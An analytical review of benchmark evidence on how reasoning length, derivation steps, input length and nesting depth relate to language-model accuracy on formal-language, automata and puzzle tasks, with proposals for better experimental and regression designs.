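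The non-deterministic context-free class still stands out. All ten of its coefficients are negative, five are significant at the 5% level for every possible class size, and timing noise would, if anything, have moved them closer to zero. More likely than not, models from 2024 and 2025 got fewer parts right on these tasks when an ordinary program needed longer to solve them, although the class has only about 20 tasks and one or two extreme ones could be producing the correlations.

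There is also a reason to expect the effect in this class, since a program for a non-deterministic language may have to try many ways of reading the string, so its running time partly measures the size of a search. RELIC provides better evidence for the same effect because it has 200 grammars, and o3's F1 score fell as the number of nonlexical rules, and with it the number of possible derivations, grew. Both results suggest that models do worse when they have more possibilities to search through. The mostly positive coefficients for regular tasks do not support the broader claim that models generally lose coherence over long chains of deduction.

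## Why longer reasoning often goes with lower accuracy

A program's running time roughly measures how many steps a task requires. The length of a model's reasoning can differ greatly from that number, because a model can write far more than the task needs or stop long before it has done enough steps. Dong and colleagues also timed the models and found that in 46 of 50 combinations of model and language class, the model got fewer parts right on tasks where it took longer. They conclude that giving models more time to reason is unlikely to overcome their limitations.

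Hard tasks make models reason for longer and also make them fail more often, so the correlation between longer reasoning and lower accuracy doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors. In experiments that vary the amount of reasoning on a fixed set of problems, more reasoning often raises accuracy considerably, though the gains shrink and sometimes stop.

### Reasoning required and reasoning produced

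Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, prove lower limits on how much reasoning some tasks require. They assume an idealised language model in which each new token can receive only a fixed amount of information about the earlier text. Such a model needs a chain of thought that grows at least in proportion to the input's length to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, or whether a path connects two points in a network. These limits depend on that assumption, since a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the input can count in a single pass.

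GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input on these tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more. Both the theory and the tests suggest that capping reasoning causes failures. When Tomlinson and colleagues set the reasoning budget too low, performance fell substantially.

In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) looked for the answer length at which accuracy peaks. They described ten kinds of task as finite automata, so every problem had a run length (the number of transitions) and a number of states. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the best answer length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states.

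A model that reasoned for exactly as long as each task required would write more on tasks with longer derivations. If it also failed more often on those tasks, longer reasoning would correlate with lower accuracy even though the reasoning did no harm.

### Reasoning time in ChomskyBench

For each model and class, Dong and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the model's response time and its pass ratio on the tasks.

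| Class | Range of the ten coefficients | Average | Negative coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | −0.34 to 0.42 | −0.03 | 8 of 10 |
| Deterministic context-free | −0.45 to 0.08 | −0.22 | 9 of 10 |
| Non-deterministic context-free | −0.61 to −0.09 | −0.41 | 10 of 10 |
| Context-sensitive | −0.53 to −0.09 | −0.30 | 10 of 10 |
| Recursively enumerable | −0.60 to 0.01 | −0.30 | 9 of 10 |

The evidence for these correlations is stronger than for the ones with program running time. Between 12 and 14 of the negative coefficients are significant at the 5% level, depending on how many tasks each class had, compared with five or six for running time. As with running time, the ten coefficients in a class are not independent.

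Dong and colleagues interpret long response times as "a symptom of the model struggling", probably because it is caught in repetitive loops. This is plausible, but if long reasoning is a symptom of difficulty, the correlation between length and accuracy doesn't show what would happen if the model reasoned for longer on the same task.

They also compare models with each other and give Qwen3-235B as an example of long reasoning with mediocre accuracy, but its accuracy was the second highest of the twelve models. Across the ten timed models, the correlation between average response time over the five classes and overall accuracy is about +0.40. That is too weak to be statistically significant with ten models, but it doesn't suggest that slower models are less accurate.

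Response time is also an imperfect measure of reasoning length, a problem that counting tokens would have avoided. It depends on the speed of the model and its hardware, the load on the server and the length of the final answer. Kimi K2, for example, was the slowest model on context-sensitive tasks, although it answers without a long chain of thought. OpenRouter can also send requests for the same model to providers with different speeds. Random delays would weaken the correlations, so the true relation between reasoning length and failure may be stronger than the correlations in the table.

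### Difficulty as a common cause

Longer reasoning can help on every task and still correlate negatively with success. As an invented example, suppose a model's chance of solving each of three tasks depends on how long it reasons, and it chooses to reason for longer on the harder ones.

| Task | Success with 1,000 tokens | Success with 4,000 tokens | Success with 16,000 tokens | Tokens the model chooses | Observed success |
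|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 97% | 1,000 | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 70% | 4,000 | 60% |
| Hard | 5% | 15% | 30% | 16,000 | 30% |

A researcher who ran the model once on each task would see only the last two columns, whose correlation is −0.94. Limiting the model to 1,000 tokens would lower average success from 60% to 45%, and giving it 16,000 tokens on every task would raise the average to 66%. The last two columns would look the same whether extra reasoning helped, had no effect or did harm.

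Even within one class of ChomskyBench, tasks differ in difficulty, as the medium and hard tasks do here.

A limit on output length adds to the negative correlation between reasoning length and accuracy. Runs that hit the limit are the longest ones, and most of them count as failures because they end without an answer.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because a weaker model may both reason for longer and fail more often. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found a correlation of −0.70 between reasoning tokens and pass rate across ten models. But raising each model's reasoning effort from low to high significantly improved five models and left four unchanged. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated itself so much that it hit the 20-step limit in 91.9% of its failed runs.

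In *TuringSpace* (2026), a benchmark of interactive visual puzzles, the corresponding correlation across ten models was −0.75. Of the four models tested at every effort setting, only some did better when the effort was raised. Weak models, unlike strong ones, reasoned for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones.

### When models give up early

In RELIC, by contrast, models eventually wrote less as the task got harder. Petty and colleagues counted the tokens that models wrote before answering whether a grammar generates a string, which is harder to determine for longer strings. As strings got longer, the count rose to a peak of about 10% of the model's output limit (about 10,000 tokens for o3) and then fell.

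A model that wrote out a full CYK table would reach its output limit before finishing the larger problems, but these models shorten their reasoning long before they reach that limit. The token counts are averages over all grammars, so some individual answers may have been much longer.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of the three gpt-4.1 models into categories. An answer was rule-based if it gave a full derivation or rigorously ruled one out, and heuristic if it argued from clues such as the length of the string. A third category covered answers that proposed a program. The share of rule-based answers peaked at short lengths, then fell quickly from about the point where token use also began to fall.

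Petty and colleagues checked the method on 62 answers they had labelled themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the majority label 83% of the time, compared with 68% for o4-mini. With so few answers, GPT-5's true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 90%. Random mistakes by the judge would make a shift from deriving to guessing look smaller than it was, so they are unlikely to have created the trend. But the judge could have exaggerated the trend if it was more likely to label an incomplete derivation as guessing when the string was long. The categories also ignore whether a derivation is correct, and Petty and colleagues warn that this classification may make the models look better than they are.

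The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, so Petty and colleagues infer from similar token counts that these models also switched to guessing, which the researchers call "quiet quitting". A model might also write less because it found a valid shortcut, but this is less likely, since a working shortcut should have kept accuracy from falling on longer strings.

Newer models can also write less when they fail on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. Average output fell from 79,100 tokens at the easiest level to 54,800 at the hardest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning on puzzles got longer with complexity until accuracy was close to collapse, and then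 got shorter.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers a different explanation for the puzzle results: the models have learned the method but avoid writing out very long lists of moves. This cannot fully explain the results on RELIC, where the final answer is a single word, although models may also avoid writing out a long search.

Difficulty can therefore make longer reasoning correlate with either lower or higher accuracy. Long reasoning goes with failure when models reason longer on hard tasks, as in ChomskyBench, and short reasoning goes with failure when they stop early, as on RELIC's longer strings. The question format may affect which happens, because a yes/no answer is easier to guess than the multi-part answers in ChomskyBench.

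### More samples and longer reasoning in ChomskyBench

Dong and colleagues also tested two ways of giving DeepSeek V3.1 more computation, sampling 32 answers per task and, separately, running the model in thinking mode, where it writes a longer chain of thought. "Best of N" means a task counts as solved if at least one of N answers is right.

| Approach | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Non-deterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable | Overall accuracy |
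|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Thinking mode | 20.8% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 4.5% | 23.1% | 35.3% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Best of 2 | 7.5% | 24.4% | 31.1% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 17.8% |
| Best of 32 | 13.6% | 46.2% | 64.7% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 39.1% |

Thinking mode made little difference overall. It scored 13.9%, but the class scores imply that there were 125 tasks, which would lower its score to 12.8%. One ordinary answer scored 12.5%.

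Thinking mode did much better on regular tasks but worse in the other four classes, a difference the overall score doesn't show. On regular tasks, one answer in thinking mode did better than the best of 32 ordinary ones. However, there were few tasks. Thinking mode solved 5 of about 24 regular tasks, where an ordinary answer would solve one or two, and 1 of 28 context-sensitive tasks, where an ordinary answer would solve two or three.

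Dong and colleagues argue that one longer chain of thought is more efficient than many samples, because reaching a similar score takes at least four samples. Their own results contradict the four-sample figure, since the best of two samples already scored 17.8%. They report no token counts for either approach, so it is unclear which used more computation.

The best-of-N score rose steadily, by about 5 points each time N doubled:

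| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 12.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% | 28.6% | 34.0% | 39.1% |

From this trend, Dong and colleagues estimate that accuracy above 90% would take more than 10,000 samples per task. At the average gain of 5.3 points per doubling, going from 39.1% to 90% would take about 9.6 more doublings, for a total of roughly 25,000 samples per task.

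The trend is unlikely to continue that far. If a single answer to a task is right with probability s, the chance that at least one of N independent answers is right is

1 − (1 − s)^N

If a model has probability s of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in N attempts approaches 100% as N grows, for any s above zero. The chance stays at zero if the model never finds the answer, which may be the case when a task's printed rules contradict its expected answer. Averaged over many tasks, the chance rises by a constant amount with each doubling of N only while enough tasks have an s close to 1/N.

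The regular tasks already depart from the trend. Their score rose by only about 1.5 points each time the number of samples doubled, and at that rate it would be about 28% at 25,000 samples. The 22 regular tasks in this experiment make up 19% of the benchmark, so overall accuracy would then be about 86% even if the model solved all the other tasks.

Dong and colleagues point out that best of N also requires a perfect checker to pick out the right answer. For a recognition task or a machine simulation, a program that can check the answer can usually compute it, making the language model unnecessary. A checker is more useful when checking is much easier than solving, as with a proposed derivation of a string.

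Some of the best-of-32 successes may also be lucky guesses. If an answer has 100 plausible values, 32 independent random guesses would include the right one 28% of the time. Majority voting, which needs no checker, raised accuracy to 17.4%, about the same as best-of-two. It did slightly worse than a single answer on regular tasks, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

### Different reasoning lengths on the same problem

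The 32 answers per task would have allowed a better test of whether long reasoning goes with failure, by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same task. This comparison removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks. Two studies from 2025 made it with mathematics and science questions.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models. On three sets of competition problems, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B's shortest answer to each question was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a random answer and 28.9% for the longest. They left out answers that hit the token limit, so truncation does not explain the gap.

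Harder questions still needed more reasoning. The same model used almost three times as many tokens on the hardest third of the questions as on the easiest third. Its correct answers to the hardest questions averaged 12,400 tokens, while its wrong answers to the easiest averaged 11,100. On the hardest third of a set of science questions, correct answers were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models.

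Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty as a confound. They sampled 16 answers per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average length and accuracy, and correlated the remaining differences. Shorter reasoning still went with higher accuracy for most of the models.

Even this comparison doesn't show that length causes failure, because a model that starts down a wrong path may write more while trying to recover. Feng and colleagues found that the share of reasoning steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length did. When they removed abandoned attempts from wrong answers, accuracy rose substantially. Failed attempts that stay in the text therefore seem to cause at least part of the harm, much as a wrong solution in the prompt can mislead a model.

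Researchers have to vary reasoning length to isolate its effect. Asking for a length in the prompt may not work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average when asked to use 256, and 735 when asked to use 1,024. Other experiments cut off the reasoning at a fixed length or changed the model's effort setting.

*ThinkBit* (2026) tested forced reasoning lengths most directly. It stopped Qwen3-1.7B after a fixed number of tokens on 500 mathematics problems and made it answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) did the same with DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 competition problems, and added the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) varied the effort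 setting for models solving mazes, and *Bench the Weights* (2026) did so for agents debugging neural networks.

| Task | Model | Amount of reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Qwen3-1.7B | 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens | 74.2%, 82.4%, 90.0% |
| Competition problems | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 500, 4,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens | 28.2%, 46.5%, 55.8%, 54.9% |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | GPT-OSS-120B | Low, medium and high effort | 25.0%, 51.0%, 72.3% |
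| Mazes | GPT-5.4 | No reasoning, low and medium effort | 12, 85 and 91 mazes solved |
| Debugging | GPT-6.2 Sol | Low, medium and extra-high effort | 49%, 35%, 50% |
| Debugging | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low, medium, high and extra-high effort | 28%, 23%, 29%, 27% |

In the first four rows, more reasoning raised accuracy by at least 16 points, on problems where a reader might have expected it to hurt, based on a correlation across tasks. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from the first step up in effort. The two debugging rows show no clear effect. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, so differences of several points between settings are within the noise.

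Zhou and colleagues attribute the 0.9-point drop in accuracy after 12,000 tokens to overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct answer. But with 60 problems, that drop is about half a problem. Their counts of changed answers are also inconsistent with their accuracies. From 12,000 tokens on, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 correct answers, which would be nearly every problem in the set. The rise in accuracy up to 12,000 tokens agrees with the other experiments, but the later decline is doubtful.

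There is better evidence that extra reasoning can hurt in particular cases. In the *ThinkBit* experiment, some compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B became less accurate with larger budgets, and one fell from 45.8% at 4,000 tokens to 37.2% at 16,000. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy, although models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

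A model may do worse with an unfinished chain of thought than with none. In one test in *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model's accuracy was 31 points lower when it had to answer after 256 tokens of reasoning than when it answered directly. Part of the gain from larger reasoning budgets may therefore come from not cutting the reasoning short.

A model's overall benchmark score can also rise while it does worse on some problems. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort settings for eight models. When one model, Inkling, went from low to medium effort, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since a model that solves a question only occasionally can easily fail four times in a row.

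The test closest to running an automaton is *LEAPS* (2026), in which models follow long series of changes, such as swaps of cups on a table. Raising the output budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens may have helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought little further gain. Some models, especially the Qwen ones, still ran out of tokens before answering. Qwen 3.5 30B ran out while writing out every swap in a 128,000-token input, a sound method that needed more tokens than the budget allowed.

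## What else changes when derivations get longer

Longer derivations tend to come with longer prompts, deeper nesting, less familiar material and longer answers. Each of these can lower accuracy even when the number of steps stays the same.

### Length and nesting depth

The expressions 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) both take three operations. For the first, a model only has to store a running total. For the second, it has to store the 5 from the left bracket while it computes the 9 from the right one. More deeply nested expressions require it to store more intermediate results at once.

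Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, tested the effects of depth and length separately in small transformers trained on nested parentheses. They gave the models two kinds of unfinished string. One repeated a finished pair, as in (a)(a)(a), which added length but not depth. The other kept opening parentheses without closing them. The grammar gives the same probabilities for the next symbol after all of these strings, so a model that had learned it would always make the same prediction. The error stayed low on flat strings of any length but grew with depth on the others. Both kinds of string are improbable under the grammar. If the training data contained fewer deep strings than long flat ones, rarity would explain part of the gap.

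They also gave GPT-5.1 Instant arithmetic expressions of both kinds. It got all five long flat ones right but only two of the five nested seven levels deep, although the flat ones contained more operations. The sample is tiny, and if both kinds were equally hard, all three mistakes would still fall on the deep ones one time in 12. But the result agrees with Valle and Reid's bracket experiment, in which greater depth reduced accuracy more than additional pairs did.

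Older work on networks trained from scratch suggests that length can also be a problem by itself. Delétang and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers and other networks did not fully generalise to longer strings on tasks above the regular level of the Chomsky hierarchy. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues objected that those networks turned one string into another, while the hierarchy is about recognition. They trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network to give yes/no answers on 18 languages. The networks still generalised perfectly to longer strings only on some regular languages and on Majority, the context-free language of strings with more ones than zeros. The transformer did so on fewer languages than the recurrent networks.

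For a finite automaton, however, these results cannot separate length from steps, because the machine makes one transition per symbol.

Length also changes how hard it is to reject a string that is not in the language. Butoi and colleagues produced half of these non-members by making small edits to members, because random strings are often too easy to reject. RELIC's published tests used random non-members. Suppose that 10% of pairs of neighbouring symbols can never occur in a language. A random string of 5 symbols then contains such a pair 34% of the time, and one of 50 symbols 99.4% of the time. Longer random non-members would therefore be easier to reject, although longer members are harder to parse.

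### The same number of steps in a longer program

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on programs in a small version of C. The prompt contained the program and the formal rules of the language, and the model had to give the final value of every variable. The table shows the three models they ran on all three sets of programs.

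| Programs | Median steps executed | Median lines of code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 20 | 19 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Translated from C++ by a language model | 180 | 106 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Generated at random by a program | 190 | 794 | 69% | 55% | 15% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell 5 points between the first two sets, although the number of steps grew ninefold, and 25 points between the last two, although the number of steps hardly changed. Under p^n, a model that completes 180 steps 94% of the time should also complete 190 steps 94% of the time, so something other than the number of steps must account for most of the second drop.

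The random programs contain loops nested six deep and conditions nested seven deep, but a typical run enters only one level of loops and two of conditions. The model therefore has to pick out the path that runs from a lot of code that never does. The table gives medians, so a minority of random programs with very long runs could also have lowered the average.

### Familiar tasks and familiar symbols

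Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked models to construct a finite automaton for a given regular language. The models solved 84–90% of the problems from public sources, but their accuracy fell by 30–64% on new ones. The new problems were either written by hand or generated by a procedure based on Arden's theorem, a rule for solving equations between regular expressions. This drop is an upper estimate of the effect of familiarity, because the handwritten problems also combined several interacting constraints, which makes them harder for any solver.

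Thimmaiah and colleagues used the same programs but changed the symbols. In one version, they replaced the usual operators and keywords with characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen, without changing what the programs computed. In another, they swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + meant subtraction. The prompt included the new rules in both versions.

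| Model | Programs | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by people | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random | 69% | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | Written by people | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | Random | 55% | 23% | 17% |
| QwQ-32B | Written by people | 98% | 86% | 7% |

Unfamiliar symbols barely lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini on short programs, but lowered it by 22 and 32 points on the random ones. If a benchmark's longer tasks were also less familiar, accuracy would fall more steeply than the extra steps alone explain. The random programs also took about twice as many tokens in the unfamiliar script, so this comparison changes length as well as familiarity.

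Accuracy also depends on how the rules are written. QwQ-32B scored 7% on swapped meanings when the prompts used very fine-grained rules, but 71% when Thimmaiah and colleagues gave it the same language in a notation with fewer, coarser rules.

### Answers that do not fit, and puzzles without a solution

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. The puzzles included the Towers of Hanoi, where the model had to list every move. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the longest lists exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the other puzzles had no solution.

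The first objection can be checked with arithmetic. A puzzle with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and writing each move takes roughly ten tokens. The Apple researchers also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100 on the ten-disk puzzle. The last column assumes a constant error rate at which half of all runs have failed by move 100.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them once | Chance of a list without errors |
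|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 41% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 17% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.08% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit of 64,000 tokens leaves no room for the full list of moves at 13 disks, or at 12 if the model also writes the list once while reasoning. Accumulated errors would already have brought accuracy to zero before that point. The reply is right that the largest puzzles could not test reasoning, but neither token limits nor a sudden loss of reasoning ability is needed to explain the failures at ten disks. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop sharply as disks are added.

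The second objection concerns a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. Even without the impossible puzzles, the models would still do badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by about the fourth move, even though it could make around 100 correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi. The Towers of Hanoi can be solved with a well-known procedure, while the river crossing requires a search, so the number of moves is a poor guide to which puzzle is harder.

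Researchers can separate output limits and missing answers from wrong steps by reporting both the share of tasks with a readable answer and the accuracy among those tasks. Panda and colleagues' arithmetic procedures are an example.

### Default settings

A model's settings matter more on long tasks, because some settings make it write little before answering, which leaves less room for intermediate results. When Lima and colleagues had models simulate Turing machines at the providers' default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Token counts suggest that the GPT models did worse because they wrote less before answering.

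In the runs without history, each call contained only the instructions and the current machine, so the ratio of output to input tokens roughly measures how much each model wrote per transition.

| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,448,000 | 5,416,000 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,035,000 | 4,404,000 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 654,000 | 362,000 | 0.6 |
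| GPT-5.4 | 1,278,000 | 565,000 | 0.4 |

The two GPT models wrote at most a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably not much more than the explanation the prompt asked for. This fits OpenAI's defaults, which leave reasoning off in both models unless the user raises the effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers. Even low reasoning effort can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.4 on mazes. Writing more doesn't guarantee a better result, since DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the most but did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

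Dong and colleagues also kept the default settings except for temperature and the number of samples. On ChomskyBench, Claude Sonnet 4 took 12 to 17 seconds per answer on average, about as long as GPT-4o, so it probably ran without its optional extended reasoning. It solved one more task than GPT-5, which took 47 to 122 seconds. The comparison therefore reflects both the models' ability and their providers' default settings.

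### Running code

A model that can run code doesn't have to carry out the derivation itself. The reply to the Apple researchers asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. It reports very high accuracy with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but it had too few trials to estimate a reliable rate. The same program works for any number of disks, so its length and the chance of a mistake in it don't depend on that number, and a plot of accuracy against steps would be almost flat.

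Tool use can also be hard to detect from outside. GPT-5.1 Thinking solved every arithmetic expression that Schulz and colleagues gave it, taking three to four minutes on each. They note that the model may have passed the expressions to a calculator or a program, so we can't tell from its perfect score whether reasoning removes the difficulty GPT-5.1 Instant had with deeper expressions.

Experiments on derivation length should either turn tools off or record each tool call and analyse the runs that use tools separately. Changing the rules of a language, as Thimmaiah and colleagues did, doesn't remove the need for this, because a model with tools could write an interpreter for the new rules.

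### Varying the steps and nothing else

The cleanest test compares inputs of the same length that need different numbers of steps. A rewriting system with the single rule ba → ab can provide such inputs. The system applies the rule to the leftmost match until no match remains. This moves every a to the front, and the number of steps equals the number of pairs in which a b appears anywhere before an a.

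| Steps | 8 symbols | 16 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | abababab | aaaa abababab bbbb |
| 16 | bbbbaaaa | aaaa bbbbaaaa bbbb |

The spaces only make the strings easier to read. Extra a's at the front and extra b's at the end never move, so they add length without adding steps. Strings in the same column have the same length, and strings in the same row take the same number of steps. Lima and colleagues similarly vary the number of Turing machine transitions independently of tape length and number of states.

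Asking for the string after exactly k applications of the rule keeps the prompt nearly identical for every k. It is also a better test than asking for the final string, because a model can find the final string by sorting the letters without applying the rule.

A model can reach the right answer without following the derivation being counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final values for 99% of the human-written programs, but the right list of rules and intermediate states for only 32%. The required answer should therefore include some of the intermediate states. A simulator can count the transitions exactly, which avoids the noise in running times.

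### A regression on steps and length

Most existing benchmarks don't have a fully crossed design. A regression can partly make up for this by estimating the effects of steps and length together. Logistic regression suits scores that are either right or wrong. If P is the probability that a model gets a task instance right, the regression is

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a_model + b_task + β · ln(steps) + γ · ln(length)

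The quantity P / (1 − P) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The term a_model accounts for some models being better than others, and b_task accounts for some tasks being harder than others at the same size. The coefficient β measures the effect of more steps when length, task and model are held fixed.

Suppose a fit gives β = −0.8, an invented value. Doubling the number of steps then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2^−0.8, or 0.57. A model at 80% accuracy falls to odds of 2.3, or 70% accuracy, and a model at 50% falls to 36%. If the standard error is 0.15, the 95% interval for β runs from about −1.1 to −0.5, so doubling the steps multiplies the odds by between 0.47 and 0.70.

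If each step fails independently with a small probability e, a run of n steps fails with probability about e·n, as long as e·n is small. The odds of success are then about 1/(e·n), so β is about −1. At lower accuracies the same model gives a steeper slope, about −1.4 around 50%. A β of −0.8 therefore means accuracy falls more slowly than a constant error rate predicts, perhaps because the data mix easy and hard instances.

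The comparison becomes exact if the regression uses ln(−ln P) as its dependent variable. If P = p^n, then −ln P = n · (−ln p), so a constant error rate gives a coefficient on ln n of exactly 1 at every accuracy. A coefficient above 1 means that the error rate is higher in longer runs.

The estimate is only useful if steps and length vary separately. A correlation of ρ between ln(steps) and ln(length) multiplies the number of answers needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ^2). With runs of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps, reaching a standard error of 0.15 takes roughly 230 answers per model if there is no correlation and about 2,400 if the correlation is 0.95. For a finite automaton that reads each symbol once, the correlation is 1, so no number of answers is enough.

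For yes/no questions, the regression needs balanced classes and a correction for guessing. Standard errors should be clustered by instance, because different models' answers to the same instance are not independent. The regression can also include nesting depth, familiarity and the reasoning setting as terms if they vary in the data. It is better to give each model its own β, since a single β would average over models whose accuracy declines at very different rates.

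### How close TempoBench and ChomskyBench come

*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) asks models to simulate Mealy machines, automata that produce an output at every transition. The 1,500 test instances use machines with 7 to 69 states and 14 to 707 transitions, and runs of 3 to 15 steps. The machine's rules probably take up most of the prompt, so prompt length depends more on the machine than on the number of steps. This separates prompt length from the number of steps better than most benchmarks do.

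They then estimated how much each feature of an instance affects simulation accuracy, and found that none of them, including the length of the run, had much effect. But runs of up to 15 steps are too short to reveal a slow decline. If models made an average of one error per 100 steps, the share of runs without an error would fall only from 97% at 3 steps to 86% at 15, and differences between machines could easily hide that drop.

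The measured drop in accuracy also depends on the metric. Step accuracy is the average share of steps with the right output and next state. Like a pass ratio, it can stay high on long runs even when few of them are correct throughout.

| Model | Steps right | Whole runs right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 77.8% | 77.4% |
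| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 78.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 33.2% |

Reasoning did not improve DeepSeek V3.2's step accuracy, but it nearly doubled the model's score on whole runs. With reasoning, almost every run was either completely right or got no credit, and Holzer and colleagues give no credit to an answer they cannot read in the required format. The model therefore probably lost more credit to missing or unreadable answers than to wrong transitions.

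TempoBench's second task seems like a natural test of step count. Given the same machine and run as in the simulation, the model has to say which inputs were necessary for an output. The direct method is to change each input in turn and rerun the machine from that point. For a run of 15 steps with two inputs per step, this takes 2 × (15 + 14 + … + 1) = 240 transitions, compared with 15 for the simulation. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 96.0% on the simulation to 32.1% on the steps where some input mattered.

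The additional transitions probably didn't cause this drop, because most models don't seem to have carried them out. More than 94% of the wrong answers from models without extended reasoning named unnecessary inputs. When Holzer and colleagues hid three quarters of the machine's transitions, DeepSeek V3.2's simulation accuracy without reasoning fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its accuracy on the necessary inputs fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. A model running the alternatives would have needed the hidden transitions.

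The explanation has also changed between versions. The first version, *Mechanics of Learned Reasoning 1* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025), reported that models scored 65.6% on the normal question about causes and 7.5% on the hard one, and attributed the drop to system complexity. The later analysis found that run length had a minimal effect on this task and path length a moderate one.

ChomskyBench separates the number of steps from length less well. Its language classes have overlapping ranges of length, but their lengths may not be matched. If regular strings ran from 5 to 40 symbols and context-sensitive ones from 20 to 200, for example, the ranges would overlap, but most context-sensitive strings would be longer than any regular one. Dong and colleagues do not list the lengths by class, so the overlap is not enough to support their conclusion that the fall in accuracy between classes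 isolates computational complexity as the main variable. Even if the lengths were matched, the comparison would show only an effect of language class, because two tasks in the same class can differ greatly in their number of steps.

The benchmark could support a much better test, because its programs can generate every task at any size. Six sizes for each of the 115 tasks would give 690 answers per model, and a simulator could count the transitions. But if steps and length rose together with a correlation of 0.95, a standard error of 0.15 would require 2,400 answers. The generators would therefore also have to produce inputs of equal length that take different numbers of steps, which is possible for many Turing machines but not for the finite automata in the regular class.
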